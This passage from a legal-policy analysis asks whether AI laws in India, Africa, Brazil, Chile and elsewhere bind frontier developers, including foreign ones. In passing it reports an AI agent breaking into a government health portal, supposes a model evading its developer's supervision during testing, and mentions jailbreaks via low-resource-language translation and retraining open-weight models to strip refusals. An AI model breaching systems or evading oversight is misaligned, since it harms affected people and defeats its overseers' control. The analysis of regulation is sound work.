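India arguably already constrains frontier developers more than the countries with tiered laws or bills do. Its rules on synthetic content went from draft to final text in four months, while Brazil's bill has been pending for three and a half years. The Indian rules apply to anyone who offers a generation tool, whatever the tool's risk tier. India also has about a billion internet users (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*), so a developer would lose far more by leaving India than by leaving Kazakhstan or Peru. Because a ministry can amend the rules without a vote in Parliament, it can respond to a new kind of harm within weeks.

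The same flexibility weakens the rules. Pattanaik points out that a single ministry can reverse a rule as easily as it can issue one, and the 2024 advisory is an example. Developers have less reason to spend money complying with a requirement that might be withdrawn in two weeks. A statute gives companies more time to lobby before it passes, but it is harder to abandon afterwards.

The threat of losing safe harbour is also weaker against AI developers than against platform companies such as Meta or Google, which host billions of posts and could not operate if they were liable for all of them. MeitY's own committee doubted that the immunity applies to many systems that generate content themselves. If OpenAI is already liable for what ChatGPT produces, threatening to remove its immunity gives the ministry little extra leverage.

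The most important difference is that India's binding rules regulate outputs, through requirements for labels, filters and removals. They do not require a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft or report an accident during training. A tiered law requires these things only if it has something like the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, and Brazil's Senate text has its own version. So India probably constrains developers more today than Peru, Vietnam or Kazakhstan, but mostly in how they adapt a product for one country. Brazil's bill could affect more important decisions if it passed with those duties intact.

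### The African Union's strategy

The AU's Executive Council, which consists mainly of the member states' foreign ministers, endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The AU wrote it with help from UNESCO. It covers 2025 to 2030 and is mostly about development: computing power, data, skills, investment, and the use of AI in farming, health and education. It gives governments common aims but no legal duties.

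The AU's strategy covers harms familiar from European debates, such as discrimination, misuse of personal data and job losses, along with damage to African values and indigenous knowledge. It recommends a layered approach in which states first apply and amend existing laws, then look for gaps, adopt national AI strategies, use tools such as impact assessments, and keep researching new risks. It does not prescribe the EU's four tiers, and its preference for existing law is closer to India's guidelines than to the AI Act.

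An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, but the AU has no comparable way to legislate for its 55 members. It usually makes binding rules by treaty, which each state must ratify. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and data protection, for example, dates from June 2014 but came into force only in June 2023, after fifteen states had ratified it. Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, Morocco and South Africa were not among them. Under Nigeria's constitution, even a ratified treaty has no domestic effect until the National Assembly passes a further law, whereas under Kenya's constitution a ratified treaty becomes part of Kenyan law.

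The AU's AI strategy is not a treaty, so it can influence national law only if governments choose to follow it, perhaps through a model law that the AU might draft later. A common African market would put more pressure on developers than any single country could, and the African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade might one day provide common rules. Heads of state adopted the protocol in February 2024, and it binds the states that ratify it. For now, frontier developers have to consider each country separately.

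### Five national texts

| Country | Text | Risk tiers | Penalties | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | Heavier duties on high-risk systems, for example in finance, public administration and surveillance | Up to 10 million naira, or 2% of a provider's annual revenue in Nigeria | Awaiting approval by the National Assembly in early 2026 |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | Unacceptable, high, limited and minimal | Reportedly up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both | Introduced in the Senate in early 2026 |
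| Egypt | Planned AI law | Officials favour grading by risk | None settled | In preparation in early 2026 |
| Morocco | "Digital X.0", a planned framework law on digital affairs | None announced | None announced | In preparation in early 2026 |
| South Africa | Draft national AI policy | A general risk-based approach, with no statutory tiers | None, because a policy cannot impose them | Withdrawn in April 2026 |

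Much of Nigeria's bill would give legal force to electronic signatures, contracts and government records. Its AI provisions would require developers of high-risk systems to submit a yearly impact assessment, and would let the regulator demand information and suspend a system it considered unsafe. The power to suspend is the provision most likely to worry a foreign company, because the fines are small. The fixed fine is about 7,000 dollars, and under the revenue-based fine a developer that earned 50 million dollars a year in Nigeria would pay no more than one million. Press reports in January 2026 said the National Assembly was expected to approve the bill by the end of March.

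Kenya's bill is the closest of the five to the European model because it adopts all four risk tiers, and it would create an AI commissioner to apply them. An individual senator, Karen Nyamu, introduced it, so it carries less weight than a government proposal. The government had set out its own priorities a year earlier in a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, which, like the AU's, emphasises infrastructure, data and research more than penalties. The bill's prison penalties would mean little to executives in San Francisco but could matter to a company's local staff.

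Egypt and Morocco had plans but no AI law. The second edition of Egypt's national AI strategy, launched in January 2025, made governance one of its main themes, and the country has had a charter for responsible AI since 2023. Morocco's digital minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, wants one framework law to cover digital services, data and AI. Such a law could leave risk tiers to later decrees, as Peru's did, or omit them.

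In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft AI policy for comment, proposing a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew it within weeks, after journalists discovered that several academic works in its reference list did not exist. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The mistake suggests that the department had too few people able to review a technical document, and the three new bodies would have needed many more. It does not show that the proposals were bad. Even without the scandal, South Africa would have had to turn the policy into a bill before it could bind any company.

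None of these five countries had a general AI law in force at the start of 2026. Most of the African cases fail, for now, at the enactment step of the argument for "yes".

### African arguments about the European model

African researchers disagree about how much of the European approach is worth copying, and much of the criticism concerns dependence. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology often does not suit African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent reliant on foreign software and infrastructure. She was writing about technology, but a similar worry applies to law. The World Bank supported the work on Nigeria's bill, and Germany's development agency helped Kenya with its strategy. National officials still decide what goes into these texts, but a donor's experts are likely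 to suggest the model they know best, and they will have left by the time officials have to enforce any resulting law.

Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist from Zimbabwe, argued in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) for basing AI ethics on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. European law mostly protects the rights of individuals. On Mhlambi's view, it is likely to miss harm to communities, such as the exclusion of a whole group from a service, when no single member can prove a loss.

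Some local harms come from frontier developers themselves, and the European tiers hardly cover them. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Nairobi employed by a contractor labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a filter. *Time* reported in 2023 that they took home less than two dollars an hour. A tiered law classifies the finished system by its use and sets no labour standards for the people who helped build it. Safeguards that work less well in local languages are another example. Researchers at Brown University found in 2023 that translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little training data often got them past GPT-4's safeguards. An African law could require developers to test their models in local languages, which a copy of the AI Act would not.

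The most practical objection to tiered laws is that they can cost African firms more than they cost the frontier developers whose models those firms use. If a start-up in Lagos builds a diagnostic tool on a foreign model, the start-up is the developer of the high-risk system and has to carry out the assessments, while the company that trained the model may only have to provide some information. Regulators' limited budgets are a related problem.

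The case for adopting the EU's tiers starts from the same shortage of resources, which makes a ready-made text attractive. African companies that sell to Europe must learn the European rules anyway. The tiers also cover the uses of AI that people in these countries are most likely to meet, such as welfare systems, credit scoring and police cameras, for which governments and local firms are often responsible. Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist who has written on African AI policy for Brookings, suggests a less ambitious first step. In *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024), she argued that governments should strengthen their data protection laws and the bodies that enforce them, since AI regulation will depend on both.

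In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Cecil Abungu, who founded a Nairobi-based research programme on AI safety, and colleagues argue that African and other Global South governments cannot leave oversight of the most capable models to richer countries. Severe harms from these models, they contend, would also reach countries that had no part in building them and that may be less able to cope. Their argument supports regulating frontier AI, but not necessarily copying the EU's risk tiers. A government that accepted it would pay less attention to lists of high-risk uses and more to what its law required of the models themselves.

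## Whether the laws cover frontier models

Of the tiered laws and bills described so far, only Brazil's is known to place duties on general-purpose models themselves. The others affect a frontier developer mainly when it sells a finished product, such as a chatbot, that falls into one of their tiers. How much they leave out depends on who is responsible for a model once someone else deploys it.

### The hospital and the company behind its model

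Suppose a hospital in Recife buys access to a general-purpose model and sets it up to suggest diagnoses. Under the text in Gomes's report, AI that assists diagnosis is high-risk if it poses a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity. As the deployer, the hospital must document the system, check its accuracy, look for discriminatory results and record how far people supervised it.

The developer of a high-risk system has separate duties, including safety tests and logs of how the system operates. These would probably not apply to the company that trained the model, because Article 18 treats a deployer that changes a system's purpose as the system's developer. The frontier company sold a general assistant and the hospital turned it into a diagnostic tool, so the hospital would take on the developer's duties as well as its own. The same would apply to a bank that used the model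 to screen job applicants.

Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho tried to amend this rule so that responsibility would shift only if the system itself changed substantially. Gomes refused because a new purpose can change the level of risk even if the software stays the same. That is a good reason, since the hospital chooses the patients and decides how much its doctors rely on the answers. But the rule leaves the frontier developer with little more than a duty to cooperate by supplying the information and technical access that others can reasonably expect, subject to trade secret protection.

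The hospital cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. A law with only risk tiers does not require anyone to check whether the same model could help someone design a pathogen, and the hospital has no reason to check, because that has nothing to do with its patients.

The wording of the risk tiers makes it difficult for a regulator to treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk from the start, even though some people will certainly use it for medical or hiring decisions. Brazil's list covers systems "employed" for the listed purposes, and the EU Act's tiers depend on the purpose the developer intended. A frontier developer can also forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service and then argue that any customer who breaks those terms is responsible.

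The prohibited tier is more useful because Article 13 requires developers to take measures to curb the use of their systems for any banned purpose. This applies equally to frontier models and specialised products, so a frontier developer would need some safeguard against customers trying to produce child sexual abuse material, build a weapon that selects its own targets, or score citizens for a government. The article sets no standard for how effective the safeguards must be.

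Zanatta and Rielli read the bans broadly. They think the bill would prohibit an app that helps young people make harmful substances from household products, and language models that play characters and encourage harmful behaviour. They cite a 14-year-old in the United States who died after compulsively using a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. However, the ban on inducing harmful behaviour covers systems with that purpose, and a company would say that its chatbot was for entertainment. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might suit such a case better, since it mentions a system's effect as well as its aim.

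### Brazil's articles on general-purpose models

The section on general-purpose and generative AI (Articles 29 to 33 in Gomes's numbering, which predates a late deletion) covers systems built on a model that can do many different tasks, and models designed to generate text, images, audio, video or code. Frontier models fit both descriptions.

Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose AI to document how they built their systems and to carry out a preliminary assessment of the risks, including any systemic risk. Article 12 makes this assessment optional for other companies. A specific rule normally prevails over a general one, so developers of general-purpose AI would be among the few companies required to classify their own systems. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wants the assessment to be compulsory for everyone and points out that the bill already exempts some activities altogether.

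Article 30 applies only if the system poses systemic risk. Before making it available for commercial purposes, the developer must:

- describe the model
- document the tests and analyses carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as appropriate and technically feasible
- document the risks that remain because nobody could mitigate them
- use only data collected and handled lawfully, including under the bill's copyright rules
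- publish a summary of the training data
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources, following the applicable standards
- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand

Most of these are duties to document something. The rules on data and energy could affect training, though developers already have a financial reason to save energy. The duty on tests doesn't name any test that the developer must carry out, so a company that ran few tests would have little to document. By contrast, the developer of a high-risk CV sorter has an express duty to test for safety.

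The section also omits several EU requirements for models with systemic risk, such as testing them against deliberate attack, protecting them from theft and notifying the regulator. The ANPD might be able to add some of these by regulation, because Article 17 requires every company that develops, distributes or deploys AI to guarantee the "segurança" (both safety and security) of its systems and leaves the details to later rules.

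Article 31 would have required more. Before a commercial release, the developer of any generative system, even one that posed no systemic risk, would have had to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. The authorities could have demanded proof of these measures.

Gomes kept Article 31 in his report of 3 December 2024 and dropped it two days later. He explained that the law must never harm free expression, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Brasil de Fato describes the change as part of a deal between the government and the opposition, which allowed the committee to approve the bill without recording individual votes. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress,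 called the provision "a bit confusing" and said that the principle of information integrity had survived. André Fernandes of the Coalizão thought the deletion weakened the text but might make little difference because that principle remained.

Both men were talking about disinformation. The deletion matters more for frontier models than they suggest, because it also removed the section's only direct duty to mitigate risks to fundamental rights and its only express right to demand evidence. A principle of information integrity replaces neither. Gomes's explanation did not require him to drop the parts on fundamental rights and the environment, which he could have kept by deleting only a few words.

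Article 32 covers models that other companies use to build services, for example through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's model. The model's developer must cooperate with those companies for as long as it provides and supports the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. Gomes limited this duty in December by adding the words "to the extent of their participation".

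Finally, Article 33 lets the ANPD, working with the other regulators, simplify or waive any of these duties according to the risk and the state of the technology. A waiver might make sense for a small Brazilian firm that generates product photographs, but the article doesn't exclude the most capable models, so frontier developers would also have a reason to lobby the ANPD. They could also write codes of good practice and, if the ANPD approved, use them to show compliance with Article 30.

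Releasing a model under a free or open-source licence does not exempt its developer from Article 30. Mecias de Jesus proposed exempting free and open standards and formats from the law unless they were high-risk, but Gomes also rejected that. However, Article 1 requires regulators to create simpler rules for such "standards and formats". It is doubtful that a downloadable model is either, but a developer could argue that it is.

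The Chamber could still remove the whole section on frontier developers' duties before the bill becomes law, without changing the risk tiers.

### Two definitions of systemic risk

Everything in Article 30 depends on whether a system poses systemic risk. The Brazilian bill defines this as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Batista (2025) quoted the same wording in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, a set of slides for the Chamber from July 2025, and proposed adding three more definitions to the article. The EU instead looks for high-impact capabilities and presumes that a model has them above a computation threshold. The Brazilian bill has no such threshold.

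Many cyberattacks would meet the Brazilian definition. Brazil's constitution protects life, security and property as individual rights and health as a social right, so a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals or empty bank accounts threatens several of these rights. Espionage against the Brazilian state fits less well, because the immediate victim is a government and not a person with rights. The EU's definition avoids this difficulty because it mentions public security and society as a whole.

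Biological misuse would affect life and health even more clearly, but it may fall outside Article 29, which requires the developer to consider the uses it can reasonably expect. A developer could say that it does not expect its customers to make pathogens. The bill's rule on human supervision of high-risk systems refers to "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, and the same phrase in Article 29 would have made clear that developers must consider such misuse.

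Loss of control is the hardest of the three to fit into the definition. If a model evades its developer's supervision during a test and harms nobody, it has not yet affected any right. A regulator would have to argue that the model might affect one later, and the developer could call this speculation. Under the EU's approach, the model's capabilities are enough for the duties to apply, so the Commission does not need to predict a particular harm.

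A determined regulator could use the bill's criteria for high-risk systems to interpret systemic risk somewhat more broadly. These criteria include serious potential harm to cybersecurity, significant risks to human health, and opacity that makes a system much harder to control or supervise. Article 29 seems to bring them into the preliminary assessment, but it refers to the wrong section of the bill, and a company resisting the broader interpretation would point to that error.

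The Brazilian definition may be better for a law meant to protect people from the systems they use. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and reproduce much of its ability with far less computation. The EU would then have to designate the smaller model individually, while Brazil's definition would cover it without a designation if its effects on rights were significant enough. The same would be true of a companion chatbot of modest ability that millions of teenagers used every day.

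The definition's main weakness is that the developer first judges whether its own model meets it, with no numerical threshold to check that judgment against. A company can easily write an assessment concluding that its safeguards make any impact on rights insignificant, whereas it would struggle to deny how much computation it used. Article 12 allows the ANPD to reclassify a system after hearing the company's defence, but that power was designed for the risk tiers, and the company could dispute whether it extends to systemic risk. Presuming that models above a computation threshold pose systemic risk, while keeping the broader definition for other models, would solve most of this problem.

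### What the other texts cover

| Text | Separate duties on general-purpose models | How it could still affect a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil (Senate text) | Yes | Also through safeguards against banned uses and identifiers in AI-generated content |
| Chile (bill) | No | A chatbot could fall into the limited-risk tier, if the company is domiciled in Chile |
| Vietnam (law) | No | The supplier of a medium-risk chatbot must classify it and notify the ministry |
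| Peru (regulation) | No | Prohibited uses; impact assessment is optional for companies |
| Kazakhstan (law) | No | Labels on synthetic content and notices to users |
| Nigeria (bill) | None known | The regulator could demand information about a high-risk system, or suspend it |
| Kenya (bill) | None known | The company's own product could fall into one of the four tiers |
| Egypt, Morocco and South Africa | No bill to assess | None yet |

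In the countries without separate duties, a developer can have different obligations for the same model. If OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to people in Vietnam, OpenAI is the supplier, but if a Vietnamese company builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model, that company is probably the supplier instead.

A model's ability to find security flaws or explain laboratory methods does not by itself put it in a higher tier in any of these countries. A program that writes code would probably be classed as minimal or low risk, even if it were also very good at breaking into other people's systems. A ministry could add such systems to its high-risk list. That might be quick in Vietnam, where the prime minister decides which systems are high-risk. But the high-risk duties were written for products such as medical software, and the ministry may learn little about a general-purpose model from a conformity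 assessment designed for those products.

### The exemption for research and testing

The Brazilian bill exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The EU has a similar exemption. This is reasonable for most AI, because a university laboratory or start-up should be able to experiment without preparing compliance documents, and a system does not affect decisions such as loan approvals until someone uses it.

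Some of the dangers of frontier models arise before release. Thieves can steal a model while its developer is testing it, and an agent with internet access can damage other people's computers during training. The European incidents of summer 2026 happened at this stage, or close enough to it for lawyers to dispute whether the AI Act applied.

Even under the exemption, laws on consumer protection, personal data, the environment and copyright apply during development, and testing "in real conditions" must comply with the AI bill itself. The bill also has some influence over the development of models that eventually go on sale, because some duties that apply on release concern earlier work. A developer can describe its safety tests or summarise its training data before a launch only if it kept records.

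The law has much less influence over models that are never released. Article 13 prohibits developing certain systems as well as using them, and the authorities can suspend a system's development as a penalty. But Article 1 exempts development before release. A company could therefore argue that the ban on developing a prohibited system does not apply until the system leaves the laboratory or enters a real-world test. The Senate could have prevented this argument by excluding prohibited systems from the exemption.

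### Four test cases

Brazil's bill best handles the case of a chatbot sold through an API. Suppose a Brazilian bank builds a customer assistant on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would have to assess the model's risks, take measures against banned uses and cooperate with the bank. If the model posed systemic risk, OpenAI would also have to prepare the documents in Article 30. The bank would have to make sure customers knew they were talking to a machine.

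The assistant's output would also need an identifier showing that AI produced it. Brazil's definition of synthetic content, unlike India's, covers text. Marking text could be technically difficult, because a hidden marker is easier to lose in text than in an image. It may be lost when a user retypes or rewords the answer. The bill softens the duty by taking the state of the art and the context into account.

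Under a law with only risk tiers, OpenAI might have no duties here unless its contract with the bank required it to help. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a small clinic or town council usually has to accept whatever the developer offers.

Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could use such models to write code or do research, and the models could still escape, be stolen or help an employee do harm.

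Brazil's bill would probably not cover models that a company uses only internally. It defines a developer as someone who builds a system to put it on the market or to use it in a service they supply. A model intended only for the company's own researchers meets neither condition. The company might instead count as a deployer, because it uses the system for its own benefit, and using a model to run a business is arguably no longer research or testing. Even so, the documents in Article 30 are due only before a commercial release, and a deployer's heavier duties apply only to high-risk uses. For example, the company would have to assess a model it used to sort job applications, but not one it used to find unknown flaws in other companies' software.

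The tiered laws elsewhere also attach duties to a model's release, so they don't cover models that developers use only internally. Legislators could close this gap by attaching duties to the end of training or the first internal use instead. But a Brazilian regulator would then have to supervise a model that runs on computers in another country and that nobody in Brazil uses, which would be difficult to justify and even more difficult to carry out.

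Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model without its developer's help. If the Chinese developer DeepSeek releases such a model and the hospital in Recife installs it on its own servers, DeepSeek may not know that the hospital exists.

The text of the bill nonetheless covers DeepSeek. Making a system available to users for the first time counts as placing it on the market even if it is free, and Article 30 applies to open-source releases. DeepSeek's best defence is that the article applies only to releases "for commercial purposes", but that argument would be stronger for a university than for a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers to its other services.

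The cooperation duty in Article 32 would add little, because it lasts only while the developer provides and supports a service, and a downloaded model can run without either. The safeguards against banned uses are also weak, because a user can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot close the user's account. Regulators could reach the hospital more easily, so it would bear most of the practical burden.

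The bill may also place duties on the wrong party. A small Brazilian company that substantially modifies another company's model becomes the developer "for the purposes of this law", and might then have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen. The European Commission's guidelines limit this problem. They treat the modifying company as the new developer only if the change uses enough computation, normally more than a third of the amount used to train the original model. The ANPD could reach a similar result by waiving duties, which would be one of the better uses of its waiver power.

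In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Suppose the same happened to a portal of Brazil's public health system.

If OpenAI had already released the agent, it might have to report the breach under Article 42, which covers serious security incidents, including grave violations of fundamental rights. The Brazilian constitution makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, but a breach with minor effects might not count as grave. The duty to report also does not apply until the regulator, the ANPD, has set a deadline and criteria for seriousness, however long that takes.

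If the agent was still in testing, OpenAI would rely on the research exemption, which excludes tests in real conditions. The ANPD could reply that an agent that reaches a real government website is being tested in real conditions, even if its developer didn't intend it. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the exclusion would protect outsiders only from planned experiments. A court might still disagree, since "testing in real conditions" usually means a deliberate trial with real users.

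Chile's bill defines "use" and "incident" more broadly, so it might cover the breach more easily, but only if the company were domiciled in Chile. Brazil's bill raises a similar problem, because even the broadest definition of an incident is useful only if the duty to report it binds a company abroad.

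## Whether the laws reach developers based abroad

To regulate a foreign company, a state needs what international lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe (make rules for the company), to adjudicate (judge it) and to enforce (make it obey). A legislature can claim jurisdiction to prescribe simply by writing it into a statute, but enforcement depends on whether the company has staff, money or customers that the state can reach.

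The classic case began in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* sank a Turkish ship in an accident on the high seas. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could apply its criminal law to him, but that no state may exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could punish the officer because he had landed in Turkey. If the *Lotus* had sailed straight to Marseille, Turkish law would still have applied to him, but Turkey could not have arrested him in France without French permission.

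Many states now accept that a country may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, though they disagree about the limits of this power. A legislature risks little by claiming broad jurisdiction, because international courts seldom get the chance to reject such a claim.

### The European tests

The EU's AI Act applies to companies abroad in two main ways. It covers any developer that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It also covers foreign developers and deployers of an AI system if people use the system's output in the EU. Without this second test, a European employer could send its job applications to a firm in another country and have an unregulated system rank them there. The second test applies only to systems, so the chapter on general-purpose models covers a frontier developer only if it places a model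 on the EU market.

A foreign developer must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a high-risk system or a general-purpose model on the market. For a general-purpose model, the representative checks that the developer has written the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. The representative must resign if it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act. Developers of open-source models need no representative unless the model has systemic risk. The representative can be a law firm, so the requirement gives the regulator a contact and a file to inspect, but not necessarily access to any of the developer's assets.

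### What the copied laws repeat

Chile's original bill follows the European tests closely. It covers developers that market AI systems in Chile, and foreign developers and deployers if someone uses the output in Chile (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024). According to the explanatory statement, the aim was to identify someone responsible for the system's use within the country. The bill also covers importers and distributors domiciled in Chile, so a regulator could pursue a local reseller of a foreign product.

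The original bill defines an authorised representative as someone in Chile who has accepted a written mandate from a developer, but it does not appear to require foreign developers to appoint one. It copies the EU's claim to regulate foreign companies but apparently omits the duty that would make that claim easier to enforce. Chile's 2024 data protection law requires only that a foreign company handling Chilean residents' data keep a working email address or similar contact.

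Congress may since have dropped the wider claim, because the shortened bill now in the Senate reportedly places duties only on companies domiciled in Chile. A narrower clause would ease one worry that Amunátegui and colleagues report from the Chilean debate, that the law might stop Chileans from working with products developed abroad.

The wording of these clauses can determine whether a law covers a foreign developer. An Argentine bill published by the Cámara de Diputados (2025) applies to people and companies that "act" in Argentine territory. A developer that answers an Argentine user's question from a data centre in Texas could argue that it acts in Texas. With a user in Chile, the same argument would fail under Chile's original text, because the user reads the answer in Chile.

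| Text | Foreign companies it claims to cover | Local representative |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market; developers and deployers of systems whose output people use in the EU | Required for high-risk systems and most general-purpose models |
| Chile (bill as introduced) | Developers that market systems in Chile; developers and deployers of systems whose output people use in Chile | Defined, but apparently optional |
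| Brazil (Senate text) | No express clause; the bill governs AI systems "in Brazil" | None |
| Vietnam (law) | Foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam | A contact point for high-risk systems; a commercial presence or authorised representative if the system needs certification |
| Argentina (2025 bill) | Those that act in Argentine territory | None known |

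Of these four countries, only Vietnam has an AI text that clearly requires a local representative, but the requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include general chatbots. India's rules for intermediaries require large social media platforms to employ compliance officers who live in India. This gives the government someone to hold responsible at Meta or Google, but not at a company that only sells access to a model.

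Courts have had little time to interpret these clauses. According to Universidad de los Andes (2026), more than 80% of the AI rules and proposals in its Latin American database were introduced in 2023 or later.

### Brazil's missing clause

The text of Brazil's bill in Gomes's report has no clause applying it to everyone whose AI systems produce effects in Brazil, wherever the company is established, and the full Senate changed only one unrelated article before passing the bill. Some commentators still describe the bill as extraterritorial, and Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, an article by a law firm, says the Senate text has this reach. The firm also places the prohibited uses in Article 9, but Gomes's text has them in Article 13, so the firm may have worked from another version.

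Article 1 of Gomes's text sets rules for the governance of AI systems "no Brasil" (in Brazil), and Article 2 refers to their development, implementation and use there. A developer in California could argue that the duties on developers do not apply to it because it developed its model in California, even if Brazilians use the model in Brazil. The ANPD could reply that Article 30 requires its documents before a developer makes a system available commercially, and that this developer made its system available to Brazilians. The ANPD's reading makes better sense of the bill, since Brazil has no frontier developers of its own and the section would otherwise bind almost nobody, but a company with good lawyers could contest it for years.

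The omission is odd because the bill's copyright chapter does address foreigners. It limits payment to rights holders who live in Brazil or in countries that would pay Brazilians on equivalent terms, but no clause specifies which foreign developers must pay. The Chamber could easily correct this by adding the EU's two tests and a duty to appoint a representative.

Other Brazilian laws fill part of the gap:

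- The data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Brazil, process the data of people there, or collected the data there. The ANPD can notify a foreign company through its Brazilian branch or office, if it has one.
- The internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil, covers foreign companies that serve the Brazilian public or have a sister company in Brazil. It makes the Brazilian branch jointly liable for the foreign company's fines.
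- The consumer code covers foreign suppliers, and consumers can sue them in Brazilian courts.

Each of these laws imposes only its own duties on developers based abroad. The ANPD could use the data protection law to ask a developer in San Francisco which Brazilians' personal data it trained on, but not to demand the results of a test for hacking ability.

Two recent developments help more, because they require foreign companies to have a representative in Brazil. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court ruled that providers of internet applications operating in Brazil must keep a seat there and a representative with full powers to answer the authorities, obey court orders and pay penalties. The lack of a representative was one of the grounds for blocking X in 2024. A law on children's online safety, in force since March 2026, also requires foreign suppliers of services that children are likely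 to use to keep a legal representative in Brazil.

ChatGPT and its competitors fit both descriptions, since they are internet services with many teenage users. A company that sells only to other businesses is in a stronger position. The court was deciding when platforms are liable for their users' posts, so a developer that hosts no posts could argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

Google, Meta and Microsoft have long had Brazilian subsidiaries, so Brazil's courts can already reach them. The missing clause matters most for developers that serve Brazil entirely from abroad.

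### A Brazilian bank that rents a foreign model

Suppose a US developer with no Brazilian office sells API access to a bank in São Paulo, which builds a customer assistant on the model. If Bill 2338 applies, the US company is the developer of the general-purpose system because it supplies the system under its own name. The bank is the deployer, and would also become the developer of any high-risk tool it made from the model. The Central Bank regulates the bank, while the ANPD is responsible for the US company.

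The ANPD now wants the documents that Article 30 requires. It can write to the developer, which may well answer to keep its Brazilian customers. If the developer refuses, the ANPD has to start formal proceedings, but the developer has no branch in Brazil to notify. Brazil and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, which provides an official channel for delivering court papers abroad, but it covers only civil and commercial matters, so a regulator's penalty proceedings probably fall outside it. The ANPD could email or publish the notice, and the developer would argue in any later case that the notice was invalid.

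If the ANPD nonetheless imposes a fine, the federal government's lawyers can ask a Brazilian court to collect it. The developer owns little in Brazil apart from its registered trademarks and the money that the bank owes it, which the judge can order the bank to pay into court. If the bank pays a million reais a month, the government might collect a million or two before the developer cut off the service, after which there would be nothing left to collect. The bank, which had broken no rule, would lose its assistant.

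Suspension is more promising. Article 50 allows the authorities to suspend the supply or operation of an AI system, and to take preventive measures before the case ends if they have good reason to fear serious harm. The developer might ignore an order to stop supplying the model, but the bank holds a Brazilian licence and would almost certainly obey an order to stop operating the assistant. A court could also order Brazilian internet providers to block the developer's API, though this would cut off all its other Brazilian customers.

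The state can therefore take away the developer's Brazilian customers more easily than it can take its money. Whether this changes the developer's conduct depends on how much those customers are worth to it. The customers may also put some pressure on the developer. If the assistant gives a bank's customer harmful advice and the customer sues the bank, the bank will want to recover its losses from the developer. A large bank can insist on a contract in which the developer promises compensation, names a Brazilian agent to receive court papers and agrees to supply the documents that regulators request. Smaller customers get standard terms, which often require disputes to go to a court or arbitrator in the developer's home country.

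Many businesses rent models through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer, so the ANPD could also pursue the cloud company. Gomes's text defines a distributor as anyone who makes an AI system available for others to deploy, and requires distributors to check that high-risk systems meet the bill's governance rules before the systems reach the market. If Amazon or Microsoft offers a foreign model to Brazilian customers through its local subsidiary, that subsidiary is arguably a distributor, though the bill exempts companies that provide only storage and data transport. However, the checking duty appears in the sections on high-risk systems and not in the section on general-purpose models, so a cloud company could argue that it need not check for the documents in Article 30.

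### The same bank with open weights

Now suppose the bank downloads an open-weight model from a public website and runs it on its own servers. The bank is still the deployer and the company that trained the model is still the developer, but the two have no contract. The bank owes the developer nothing, so a court has no payments to seize. An internet provider cannot block the model either, because the model runs without a connection to the developer.

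A court could order Brazilian providers to block the download page, but this would not affect the copies already in Brazil, and other websites would soon offer the same files. The ANPD can order the bank to stop using the model, and can pursue a Brazilian cloud company that offers it as a service. None of these orders costs the developer anything directly. A developer that also sells an API or a phone app in Brazil has more to lose, since the authorities could restrict those products or pursue the revenue.

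Chile's original bill exempts open-source components unless a developer markets them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. Brazil's text has no such exemption, but compliance would be close to voluntary for a developer that earns nothing in Brazil.

### Collecting a fine in the United States or China

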